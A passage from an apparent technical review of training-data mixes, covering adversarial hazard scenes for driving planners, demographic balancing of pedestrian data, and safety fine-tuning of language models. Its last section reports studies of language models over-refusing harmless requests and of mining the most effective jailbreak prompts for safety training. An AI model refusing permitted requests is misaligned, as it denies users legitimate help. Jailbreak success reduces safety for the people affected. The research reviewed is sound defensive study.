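Adding a few well-chosen hazards to driving data can have a large effect. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) designed 50 scenes for each of two planners to target that planner's weaknesses.

Finding such a scene takes many attempts, and rendering each attempt as realistic video takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. The researchers therefore copied the part of the planner that makes decisions and trained a small network to give it the positions of vehicles and lanes directly, without camera images. Software could then adjust another vehicle's steering and acceleration, step by step, toward a collision with the path that the planner chose. A separate program looked for the safest escape, which became the correct answer for training. The researchers discarded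 the 15% of attacks for which it found no escape, and they rendered only the final 50 scenes as video. The whole process took about 100 processor-hours per planner.

For fine-tuning, they mixed these scenes with ordinary nuScenes data and repeated each one eight times, so hazards made up about 13.6% of the training samples. They also tried 50 scenes of three other kinds with the same training recipe. In "recovery" scenes, the car had to return to a normal path after a disturbance. In scripted scenes, a stopped or oncoming vehicle was in its way. In near-pass scenes, another vehicle came close without hitting the car, and the correct response was to drive as the human driver had.

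The table gives collision rates on ordinary nuScenes driving and in NeuroNCAP, a simulator in which the planner must avoid a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle.

| Added scenes | SparseDrive, hazards | SparseDrive, ordinary | DiffusionDrive, hazards | DiffusionDrive, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.094% | 37.5% | 0.079% |
| Recovery | 23.8% | 0.114% | 34.7% | 0.090% |
| Scripted | 17.9% | 0.116% | 34.3% | 0.095% |
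| Near-pass | 19.1% | 0.135% | 38.8% | 0.080% |
| Designed for the planner | 12.2% | 0.088% | 19.2% | 0.071% |

The designed scenes roughly halved collisions in the simulator without raising the collision rate in ordinary driving. They did move the planners' ordinary paths slightly further from the human driver's, with the average distance rising from 0.609 to 0.668 meters for SparseDrive and from 0.574 to 0.580 meters for DiffusionDrive. The other kinds of scene did less for safety, and ordinary collision rates were slightly higher with each of them, by at most 0.041 percentage points. For five of the six combinations of scene type and planner, the increase was at least as large as the standard deviation across three training runs, so these scenes may do some harm to ordinary driving.

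Since the number of scenes was the same each time, the large differences must come from what the scenes contained and which response they taught. For DiffusionDrive, the reduction in collision rate ranged from nothing to almost half. Even well-designed hazards may not help another system as much. Training DiffusionDrive on the scenes designed for SparseDrive lowered its collision rate only to 30.8%, compared with 19.2% when it was trained on scenes designed for it. A shared public set of hazard clips may therefore be much less useful to a given team than its size suggests.

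Results also depend on the response the model is trained to give in each clip. Using the scripted scenes, Seyam and colleagues compared three versions of the target response for DiffusionDrive. The collision rate was 34.3% with responses from an existing planning method, 33.1% when the response was always to brake hard, and 30.8% with the escape maneuvers they computed. Adding more clips with poor target responses may therefore not help much.

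As in the *RiskStage* experiments, a team that checked only intended paths could have been misled. Training on near-passes reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate on a set of recorded near-passes from 1.67% to 0.63%, the lowest rate for any training set. In the simulator, however, the same planner crashed slightly more often than before.

### Do hazards need the detector's data?

Before designing their scenes, Seyam and colleagues asked why the planners crashed. For each collision in the simulator, they checked whether the system had detected the other vehicle beforehand. They counted a vehicle as detected if the system found it at least half the time while it was between 5 and 35 meters away. DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. DiffusionDrive's figure never fell below 89% under stricter or looser thresholds. With crossing vehicles,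 DiffusionDrive crashed half the time even though it had detected every vehicle it hit.

The researchers therefore froze the parts of each system that detect objects and trained only the planning part. Hazard scenes used this way don't displace examples of children in the detector's training data, and they require computing time rather than hours of labeling.

Better detection may still be needed despite this result. Every threat in the simulator was a vehicle, which is much larger than a child, and planner training can't help with a child the detector never reports. The standard for detection was also lenient. If a system detected a vehicle only half the time and misjudged its speed, the resulting crash would still count as a planning failure. A team should repeat this analysis with pedestrians, separately for each group, before deciding that its hazard problem lies in planning.

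Developers also choose whether to freeze the detector. Xie and colleagues froze UniAD's image-processing layers but let almost all of DiffusionDrive change, including its image-processing layers. When those layers can change, hazard scenes can affect how well the system finds people, but whether they did can't be determined from the driving scores.

### How many clips of each hazard to buy

Once a team knows which hazards help, it has to divide its budget among them. The selection method of Dimlioglu and colleagues, which repeatedly chose a clip from the city with the largest expected gain, can do this with a saturating curve for each kind of clip:

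gain_i(n) = a_i (1 − e^(−n/τ_i))

Here n is the number of clips added from kind i, a_i is the most that kind can add to the driving score, and τ_i controls how quickly the gain levels off. The system reaches 63% of that maximum gain after τ_i clips and 95% after 3τ_i.

As an invented example, suppose that cut-in clips and debris clips can each add up to 6 points in total, but that τ is 500 for cut-ins and 2,000 for debris. The first cut-in clip adds four times as much as the first debris clip, so the method starts with about 690 cut-ins. It then adds four debris clips for every cut-in. With 3,000 clips in total, it selects about 1,150 cut-ins and 1,850 debris clips, for an expected gain of 9.0 points. An equal split would give 8.9, and cut-ins alone only 6.0. As with the mixes of demographic groups, avoiding extremes matters more than finding the exact optimum.

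The curve flattens but never turns down, so it can't represent a larger share of hazards making the driving worse, as may have happened with UniAD. This is less of a problem for Dimlioglu and colleagues because they add clips to an existing training set without removing its ordinary driving. It would be a serious problem for a team that has to remove an ordinary clip for every hazard it adds.

When choosing among clips of the same kind, the published method starts with those on which the current system already scores well. That may suit clips sorted by city, but for hazards it would leave the system's worst failures until last. A team could reverse the order, although the results from *RAD-2* suggest leaving out clips that the system fails every time. Very rare hazards may also have too few clips to fit a curve. For example, the 80 or so most dangerous clips in nuReasoning probably wouldn't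 be enough to fit separate curves for several kinds of near-collision.

The team chooses what the method counts as success. Dimlioglu and colleagues combine nine measures, including collisions, progress, lane keeping and comfort, and their framework allows others. A team could add the miss rate for children. It could then use the method to value a clip of children at a crossing and a clip of a near-collision in the same units, and see which was more worth adding to the training data. The team would still have to decide how much weight to give the miss rate.

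### Who appears in the hazard clips

To add such a measure, or to check whether hazard training helps everyone equally, a team needs to know who is in the clips. Neither nuReasoning nor WOD-E2E lists age, gender or skin tone among its labels. In WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues label the type of scene and, for part of the dataset, include human ratings of several possible paths. In nuReasoning, Huang and colleagues label objects and decisions in much more detail, but they group pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users, crowds and children into one category for vulnerable road users. Someone searching for children would have to rely on the written descriptions, which may not mention them.

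Adding the labels later would be difficult, because Huang and colleagues blur faces before releasing the data. Annotators already disagreed often about gender in the datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues labeled. With blurred faces, they would probably mark more people as unknown, especially those whose winter coats and gloves cover their skin. An audit of skin tone could then mainly cover people in summer clothes.

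Age is easier to recover because it also shows in height. nuReasoning includes three-dimensional boxes based on laser measurements, so an auditor can estimate a pedestrian's height in meters at any distance. This would help distinguish a child from an adult who looks small because they are far away, which a box in a camera image can't do by itself. An auditor relying on height would still confuse some children with wheelchair users or crouching workers. An auditor can't estimate height this way in WOD-E2E, which Huang and colleagues list as having no object labels.

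A company could instead label people before blurring the images and publish only the labels. That would make later audits possible, but the company would have to record sensitive characteristics of people who never agreed to it.

The artificial hazards avoid this problem only because they put nobody but drivers and passengers at risk. Seyam and colleagues' generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists, so a team that used them to train a whole system would lower the share of its images that show people. Xie and colleagues insert a vehicle into an existing scene and keep the rest of the street. A child on the sidewalk is normally still there in the dangerous version, although the inserted vehicle threatens the car and not the child. The share of hazards can therefore rise without reducing the number of children.

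## Adding examples of vulnerable people in dangerous scenes

Xie and colleagues' generated scenes give a planner training examples of children and of hazards, but none of children in hazardous scenes. A team can create the same gap in real data by filling its quotas for children and hazards separately.

### Two balanced totals and a nearly empty cell

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clips with one pedestrian each. One engineer supplies 5,000 clips of children on ordinary streets. The other supplies 5,000 near-collisions, 3% of which happen to involve a child. About half the clips show children and half show hazards, so both requests look satisfied, but only 150 clips show a child in danger. Even if exactly half the clips showed children and exactly half showed hazards, anywhere from 0 to 5,000 could show both.

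In this mix, 97% of the 5,150 children are in safe scenes, while every adult is in a dangerous one. An end-to-end system could also wrongly learn from this that it doesn't need to brake when a child is in view.

Sampling by cell prevents this. The training software first picks a cell, using probabilities set by the team, and then picks an example from that cell. With equal probabilities, each of the four cells would supply about 2,500 examples, and a pedestrian's age would not help predict whether a scene was hazardous. The shares don't have to be equal for this to work. In the least harmful mix of the earlier four-cell budget, children were also about as common in hazards as in ordinary scenes.

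In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a team equalizes the wrong groups. With one of their four datasets, they trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They chose the training images so that a pacemaker usually went with fluid, and made this link stronger for one sex (95% of images) than for the other (80%). In the test images, pacemakers were unrelated to fluid. The network did worse on one sex, so the obvious remedy was to equalize the sexes.

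Defining groups by only the second attribute, such as sex, made overall results worse in 10 of 16 experiments across four datasets and four methods. In one set of results, accuracy for the worse-off group was 70.5% with no correction and 69.4% with that attribute equalized. Grouping the data by misleading clue and correct answer raised it to 77.9%, and grouping by all three attributes raised it to 79.2%. These experiments contain no hazards, but equalizing ages in the 10,000 clips would similarly leave the link between children and safety in place.

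### How quickly the cells multiply

The number of cells is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. The table starts with the eleven scene categories Xu and colleagues used for Waymo's logs and divides 10,000 clips equally among the cells.

| Attribute added | Values | Cells | Clips per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene category | 11 | 11 | 909 |
| Child, adult or older adult | 3 | 33 | 303 |
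| Day or night | 2 | 66 | 152 |
| Mobility aid, including none | 5 | 330 | 30 |
| Gender | 2 | 660 | 15 |
| Lighter or darker skin | 2 | 1,320 | 8 |

Ordinary driving won't fill these cells evenly. If 3% of pedestrians are children, 1% are in hazards, 20% are out at night and 0.1% use wheelchairs, and these are all independent, then about one pedestrian in 17 million is a child in a wheelchair in danger at night. (The last two shares are invented.)

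A team can avoid most of this growth by crossing the scene categories with each of the other attributes separately. That gives 11 × (3 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 2) = 154 combinations instead of 1,320. Each clip counts toward five of them, so the average combination gets about 325 clips. The team would then know that it had enough children and enough wheelchair users at intersections, but it might still have no children in wheelchairs there. It should keep the full cross for attributes that are likely to matter together, such as age and darkness.

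### Searching the logs

The most direct way to fill a scarce cell is to search stored images for real examples. An image-and-text model converts each image and a written query, such as "person in a wheelchair", into lists of numbers. Software ranks the images by how close their numbers are to the query's, and people check the top results.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) tests how well search methods find rare objects and people in driving images. Annotators inspected 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets and marked 90 rare categories, including wheelchairs, strollers, and people with sticks or crutches, but there is no category for children. They spent more than a minute on each image on average, or over 7,000 hours in total. Each of the 30 rarest categories appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images. Written queries worked better than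 example pictures, and further training helped, but the researchers still call the results "unsatisfactory".

Embacher and colleagues note that small or distant objects are particularly hard to retrieve, and that selecting scenes in advance can exclude difficult cases. Like the methods behind nuReasoning and WOD-E2E, a search for children may therefore leave out the ones that the detector misses. To find some of these children, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the low-ranked images.

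The query must also specify both the vulnerable person and the danger. Huang and colleagues searched for nuReasoning clips with a prompt for children and wheelchairs "in or near the roadway in risky positions or motions". But even a perfect search can only find what the fleet recorded. Xu and colleagues kept about 2,070 miles of difficult driving from 6.4 million miles. If 3% of the miles they kept involved a child in danger, that would be only about 62 miles.

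### Sampling from the worst-performing cell

A team that doesn't know which cell needs more data can use the model's errors to choose. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) measure the model's loss for each group on a fixed comparison set, draw a new example from the group with the highest loss, update the model on that example, and repeat. When several attributes matter, they treat every combination as a group, so the same procedure works for cells.

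For simple models such as logistic regression, the researchers prove that this procedure approaches the best possible result for the worst-off group. After T updates, the remaining error is the sum of a term proportional to 1/√T and a term that depends on how many comparison examples the smallest group has. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the procedure did improve results for the worst-off age group when the researchers trained a small network on hospital records to predict readmissions.

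Its main failure, like group DRO's, is that a cell that stays hard can take up most of the training. To limit this, Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing from the whole population with probability p and from the worst group otherwise. With p = 0.5, a cell of children hidden behind parked vans could take at most about half the training.

Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, set a minimum number of examples for each group so that none is neglected. After t rounds, a group with fewer than t^ξ examples gets the next one, where ξ is a setting between 0 and 1. If every group has enough, the next example goes to the group with the highest plausible error, given the uncertainty in its estimate. This works well with few groups but badly with many. With ξ = 0.5, four groups can all reach the minimum after 16 rounds, but 1,320 groups need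 about 1.7 million. Until then, the minimum determines almost every draw, and the estimated errors have little effect.

The theory behind this method also assumes that a larger share of the data always improves a group's results, which the X-ray experiments in an earlier section contradict. It further assumes that the best model for one group does better on that group than on any other. A detector trained only on children at night could easily do better on adults in daylight. Abernethy and colleagues say this assumption often fails in practice.

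Both procedures need somewhere to draw new examples from. For a cell with 30 clips, they can only tell the team to find more.

### Creating the scenes

The team can also generate examples. Several driving studies create pedestrians in risky situations, but few of them control who the pedestrians are.

*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses real conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians in traffic videos to generate new conflicting paths. The method turns each path into a walking or running human figure and places that figure in a 3D reconstruction of a recorded street. It is meant for testing driving systems, not training them. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026) lets developers set how often pedestrians cross the road in simulated scenes. *SynDiff-AD* (2024) generates training images for underrepresented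 conditions such as rain, not for underrepresented groups of people.

The closest match is *X-World* (2021), in which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues added wheelchair and cane users to a driving simulator that already had models of adults and children. They produced 72,000 images with 18,803 wheelchair users, 25,575 cane users and many near-crashes. They also labeled 383 real images, mostly from online videos, which showed 264 wheelchair users.

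A network first trained on everyday photographs and then on the simulated images scored 5.1% average precision for wheelchair users in real images. With real images instead, it scored 28.2%, and with both it scored 30.3%. For a network first trained on street scenes, the three figures were 5.1%, 29.4% and 30.0%. So simulated images were a poor substitute for real ones but may have helped slightly as an addition. However, adding them lowered the first network's score for cyclists and other riders from 17.6% to 9.5%. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number of near-crashes, so these results don't show whether a wheelchair user in danger is a more useful example than one on a quiet street.

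The main problem with synthetic scenes is this gap between generated and real images. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tries to narrow it by inserting virtual pedestrians into real street photographs, but warns that the networks that make them look realistic tend to add visual artifacts. If only the children in danger are artificial, a detector could learn to recognize the artifacts instead of the children. A team could reduce this risk by generating some adults and some safe scenes in the same way.

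### Checking generated examples

Generated scenes can also be physically wrong. Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem at the carmaker Li Auto in *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events*. Their model identifies recorded emergency stops in which the car braked too late or for no reason. Correct stops outnumbered late ones by about 50 to 1. To create more late stops, the researchers moved the obstacle closer in records of correct ones, so that the car stopped too near it or hit it. They rejected any record in which the moved obstacle overlapped another road user.

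When the model caught 90% of late stops, 49.8% of the stops it flagged as late really were late. Adding one synthetic example for every two real ones raised this to 53.3%, and adding one for every real example raised it to 56.5%, but adding two for every real example raised it only to 55.2%. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their check covers only positions. Other drivers would also have reacted differently to an obstacle in a new place. The records contain positions and speeds instead of images, so the best ratio for video could be quite different.

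Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, used a stricter filter for generated crash records. They trained a committee of models only on real crashes, from a set of 1,477, and scored each generated record on whether the models supported its label, whether it was clearly separate from other injury levels, whether the models agreed with one another, and whether there were similar real crashes nearby. The best version of this filter found more of the minor-injury crashes than any other combination of checks they tried.

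Such a committee could reject the pedestrian images that are needed most. If detectors trained on real data often miss children at night, they will also rate a realistic picture of a child at night poorly. People should therefore review a sample of the rejected images as well as the accepted ones.

### Adding scans or reallocating them

The clearest comparison between adding examples and reallocating them comes from medicine. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained networks to recognize COVID-19 in chest scans. They divided patients into ten cells, by two sexes and five age groups, and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

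MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of sick and healthy scans that the network classifies correctly, FP is the number of healthy scans it labels sick, and FN is the number of sick scans it labels healthy. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a cell has 90 sick scans and 10 healthy ones, and the network labels 89 of the sick scans and 9 of the healthy ones as sick. Its accuracy is 90%, but its MCC is only 0.19.

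The table gives the average over the ten cells and the score for the worst one.

| Training data | Average | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real scans | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced subset of the real scans | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic first, then 585 real | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52 |

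Balancing the real scans raised the worst cell's score slightly but lowered the average. Adding the same number of synthetic scans for every cell to plenty of real ones raised both. With only 500 real scans, the same synthetic scans gave worse results than the full real set. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as harm from the synthetic scans, but they did not test 500 real scans alone, which might have done even worse. Training on the synthetic scans first and the few real ones afterward more than tripled the worst cell's score compared with mixing them.

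These results are weaker evidence for adding synthetic data than they look. The image generator was trained on 62,829 real scans of 644 other patients, so the synthetic scans carried information from a second, larger real dataset. The researchers also appear to have tested the networks on those same real scans. If so, the synthetic images may have leaked information about the test patients. The balanced subset necessarily had fewer scans than the full set, so some of its lower average may come from lost data. The paper calls the subset "class-balanced", so it is unclear whether the researchers equalized the cells or only the diagnoses.

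One comparison avoids most of these problems. The researchers used the same generator to make two sets of synthetic scans, one in the natural proportions and one with cells of equal size. Training first on the natural set gave an average about 0.12 lower than training first on the balanced set. Balance therefore seems to have helped, but the balanced set also had equal numbers of sick and healthy scans in every cell, which may have removed a misleading link between age and disease.

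A separate classifier identified the intended age group in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic scans, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Either age is hard to see in a chest scan or the generator often produced the wrong age. A driving team should run the same check, because if its generator produces small adults when prompted for children, the cell will appear filled but still lack examples of children.

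The comparison with driving is loose because the network analyzed whole chest scans taken in a standard position. In driving, a detector has to find a small figure in a changing scene, and a planner must also learn how to respond.

### Varying both shares at once

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of a demographic group and the share of hazards together. Alloula and colleagues crossed two attributes without any hazards, and Zhang and colleagues combined disability with near-crashes without varying either share.

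A basic version of the experiment would train models on nine mixes of equal size, combining children as 3%, 10% or 30% of pedestrians with hazards as 1%, 10% or 50% of scenes. Three runs of each mix would make 27 runs. The team should add a tenth mix with the same shares of children and hazards as one of the nine, but with no children in the hazard scenes. Comparing models trained on those two mixes would show how much examples of children in hazards help.

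### How many test examples one cell needs

To judge any of these methods, the team must measure the miss rate within the scarce cell. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't real and a 20% risk of overlooking one that is. If it tests two detectors on separate sets of people, each set needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. For a five-point improvement, the result depends on the starting point.

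| Change in miss rate | People per detector |
|---|---|
| 63% to 58% | 1,500 |
| 40% to 35% | 1,470 |
| 20% to 15% | 900 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 |

The first row is close to the average miss rate for children at night in the study by Li and colleagues, whose night images included about 71 children. With a sample of that size, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more. In the earlier invented dataset, 30 of every 100,000 examples showed a child in a hazard, so finding 1,500 such examples for testing would mean searching through 5 million examples.

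Testing both detectors on the same people reduces the number needed, because only the people on whom the detectors disagree affect the comparison. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 470 children if the detectors disagree on 15% of them, and about 940 if they disagree on 30%. Checking ten cells while keeping the overall risk of a false finding at 5% raises the 1,500 in the first row to about 2,500.

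These figures assume independent examples, but consecutive frames of the same child are correlated. With ten frames per child and a correlation of 0.5, the team would need 8,250 frames of 825 children to match 1,500 separate children. The same problem affects the medical results. The smaller real test set had about 90 scans per patient, so a cell with fewer than 200 scans may represent only two or three people.

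Synthetic test images can help identify which cells need attention. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated each cell's MCC from synthetic images and from a small real test set, then compared both estimates with those from a much larger real reference set. In cells with fewer than 1,500 scans in the small real set, the synthetic estimates were off by 0.08 on average and the small set's by 0.18. In larger cells, the small set's estimates were more accurate, with an error of 0.07 against 0.18 for the synthetic ones. Here too, the generator had trained on many of the scans in the reference set, which probably makes the synthetic estimates look more accurate than they would otherwise.

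Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues ran a similar test on pedestrians, using 1,000 simulated images of a crosswalk in sunny weather. An ordinary detector found 71% of people without a mobility aid but only 51% of wheelchair users. The detector had never trained on the simulator's images, and part of the gap may come from how the simulator draws wheelchairs. A team could use such a result to decide which real clips to search for first.

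## Safety examples, refusals and language balance in fine-tuning language models

Researchers compare training mixes more often with language models than with driving systems, because fine-tuning a language model may take only a few thousand written examples and about an hour of computing. The rare hazards here are dangerous requests, such as asking for help with a bomb or a fraud. The equivalent of a false alarm is over-refusal, when a model refuses a harmless request, much as a car might brake for a hazard that isn't there.

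### Three kinds of request

A developer can fine-tune a model on three kinds of example, as *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) does. Ordinary requests are paired with helpful answers, and dangerous requests with refusals. Harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), are also paired with helpful answers. Evaluators then measure the attack success rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that get a harmful answer, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The attack success rate corresponds to a detector's miss rate.

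Without the third kind, a model tends to refuse too broadly. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, mixed 1,000 refusals of dangerous requests into 20,000 ordinary examples, making refusals less than 5% of the data. The two larger models they trained then resisted more than 90% of dangerous requests, but also refused more than 20% of harmless lookalikes. Partway through training, their smallest model gave refusal a probability of about 10% even when asked to describe how a hurricane forms.

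Their explanation is that training on one request x changes the model's answer to another request x′ roughly in proportion to how similarly the network treats the two:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large when training on the two requests would change the network's parameters in similar ways. Lu and colleagues tracked K for 25 dangerous requests, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary requests. K between the dangerous requests and the lookalikes stayed high throughout training, so learning to refuse one kind also made the model more likely to refuse the other.

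This is the same sharing between groups as in the scaling model, but here it does harm because a dangerous request and a harmless one that resembles it need opposite answers. Lu and colleagues therefore add a training stage that separates the network's internal representations of the two kinds of request before it learns to refuse. Alloula and colleagues instead brought the representations of X-rays from different patient groups closer together.

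### A safety set that outgrew the rest

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) provide the clearest case of one kind of example crowding out another. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, they describe teaching a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse dangerous requests. To improve safety, they raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals from them, but left the number of general examples at 200. General data therefore fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

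They fixed this in two steps. First they raised the number of general examples to 1,700, which brought their share back to almost half. The model still refused some requests it should have answered, such as questions about how to help a friend in crisis, so they then added more examples of helpful answers and oversampled those about crises.

| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers to sensitive requests | General examples | Dangerous requests refused | Over-refusal |
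|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Third | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| Fourth | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

These tests used only 16 dangerous requests and 34 harmless ones. The last drop in over-refusal was from eight harmless requests to four, and the changes in safety amount to one or two requests. On larger tests, the fourth version refused 97.2% of 218 dangerous requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The researchers read the six answers that their software hadn't counted as refusals and found only one real safety failure.

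Menezes and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment, keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed while varying the general share from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. Models trained with a general share of up to 30% refused all 16 dangerous requests, and those trained with higher shares refused 14 or 15. They recommend a 40% share, but they trained only one model at each share, and the rise in over-refusal at 60% amounts to two more refused requests.

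Raising the general share also enlarged the training set. With the other examples fixed, a share of 10% means about 200 general examples and a share of 60% means about 2,700, so the whole set more than doubled. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training or more varied text. The second version had nearly the same general share as the 10% run but half as many helpful answers to sensitive requests, and it wrongly refused 17 requests instead of 11, which suggests that those answers mattered as well.

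### How many lookalikes to add

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, searched directly for the best numbers of dangerous requests and lookalikes. With dangerous requests alone, raising the number from 600 to 1,200 cut the share of unsafe answers from 2.75% to 0.85%, and adding another 600 cut it only to 0.70%. They then tried 15 combinations, with 1,000 to 1,400 dangerous requests and 600 to 1,400 lookalikes. The table shows the results with 1,200 dangerous requests.

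| Lookalikes added | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 800 | 1.45% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.10% | 2.8% |
| 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,400 | 1.20% | 1.8% |

The first 600 lookalikes removed two-thirds of the over-refusal, and later ones removed much less. The researchers chose 1,200 of each kind, but similar numbers work almost as well. With 1,400 of each, the model gave one fewer unsafe answer in 2,000 and one more false refusal in 500.

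Each of those runs added lookalikes without removing anything. Li and colleagues also compared training sets of 2,400 examples each, which is closer to the fixed-budget problem. These results are averages over outside benchmarks.

| Training set of 2,400 | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Lookalikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

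Replacing half of the dangerous requests with harmless lookalikes halved over-refusal and added about two points of unsafe answers. Replacing the other half cut over-refusal by another ten points, but unsafe answers rose by 23 points. As in the driving experiments, a mix of the two worked better than either extreme.

Over-refusal was far higher on these benchmarks than in the search, where it had fallen to almost 1%. In the search, the researchers had used the same procedure to make the lookalikes for training and testing, and they had also used different training settings. A team that tunes its mix only on test requests that resemble its own training examples could easily and mistakenly think it has solved over-refusal.

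### Training on the hardest attacks

Many dangerous requests are jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick the model into answering, for example by asking it to play a role. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, looked for the jailbreaks that worked best against a given model. They had the model answer each of 5,000 jailbreaks 64 times and recorded how often a majority of three automated judges found the answer harmful. They kept the prompts that succeeded only some of the time, then trained the model on the half that succeeded most often, using its own safe answers as the targets.

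A second version alternated these prompts with harmless ones written like jailbreaks. A third version used a random half of the jailbreaks instead of the hardest, again with one harmless prompt for each.

| Model and training | Attack success | Refusal of harmless lookalikes | Refusal of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, no added training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
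| Hardest half only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half, mixed one to one | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed one to one | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, no added training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Hardest half, mixed one to one | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed one to one | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Models trained only on attacks refused almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. The attacks themselves must have caused this, because fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary requests did not. Mixing the two partly reversed the effect. With mixed data, the larger model let 30 more attacks succeed per 1,000 but answered 348 more harmless lookalikes per 1,000. If users send ten harmless lookalikes for every attack (an invented ratio), the model answers 116 more harmless requests for each additional attack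 that succeeds.

Fine-tuning on the hardest attacks gave better protection than fine-tuning on a random half, but also led to more false refusals. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier attacks in the random half taught the model finer distinctions. One driving planner may have shown a similar effect when too many hazards in its training data seemed to make it brake and swerve without cause.

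Model size also affects the balance. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that its smaller models needed a larger share of safety data than its larger ones to become equally safe, and that their false refusals were harder to keep low. That finding is now old, but in the newer results the 3-billion-parameter model also refused more harmless lookalikes than the 8-billion-parameter one with the same one-to-one mix. A developer can't assume that a mix tuned on one model will suit a smaller version.

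### Which safety examples help

The effect of safety data depends on its content as well as its quantity, so the same amount can help or do harm. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which developers accidentally make a safe model less safe by fine-tuning it for an ordinary task, such as mathematics or translation. A common remedy is to mix in safety examples. The researchers added one for every 100 task examples and compared ways of choosing them.

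Their own method looks for examples that teach the model something it doesn't already do. They first recorded the network's internal representations of 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers. For any answer, R measures how much closer its representation is to the average refusal than to the average harmful answer. Each candidate example then gets the score

score = R(reference answer) − R(model's own answer)

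and the method picks the examples with the highest scores. If the model already refuses a request, another refusal of it adds little.

The table shows attack success for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, averaged over seven tasks, with safety examples from two public collections.

| How the safety examples were chosen | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 20.2% | 20.2% |
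| At random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals, spread evenly over types of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Refusals with the highest scores | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the attack success rate, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise in that collection. The last two methods kept only refusals of harmful requests, so part of their advantage over random choice comes from that filter. Comparing those two with each other is fairer, and in that comparison the scores halved attack success on BeaverTails but made only a small difference on Aegis. When the researchers varied the share of safety data alongside mathematics problems, safer models generally refused more harmless requests. A larger share of BeaverTails examples made the model less safe, so a developer can't predict the effect of adding 5% safety data from the percentage alone.

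Spreading safety examples evenly over types of harm is similar to limiting the share of work zones among driving hazards. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested this balancing in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, using 20,000 ordinary examples and between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. With 150 safety examples, attack success was 27.4% when they chose the examples at random, 23.4% when they balanced the types of harm, and 20.4% when they also used only refusal examples. With 1,000, all three rates were between 6% and 7%. Covering every type of harm seems to matter most when there are few safety examples, because a large random sample already includes some of each type. They also found that too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

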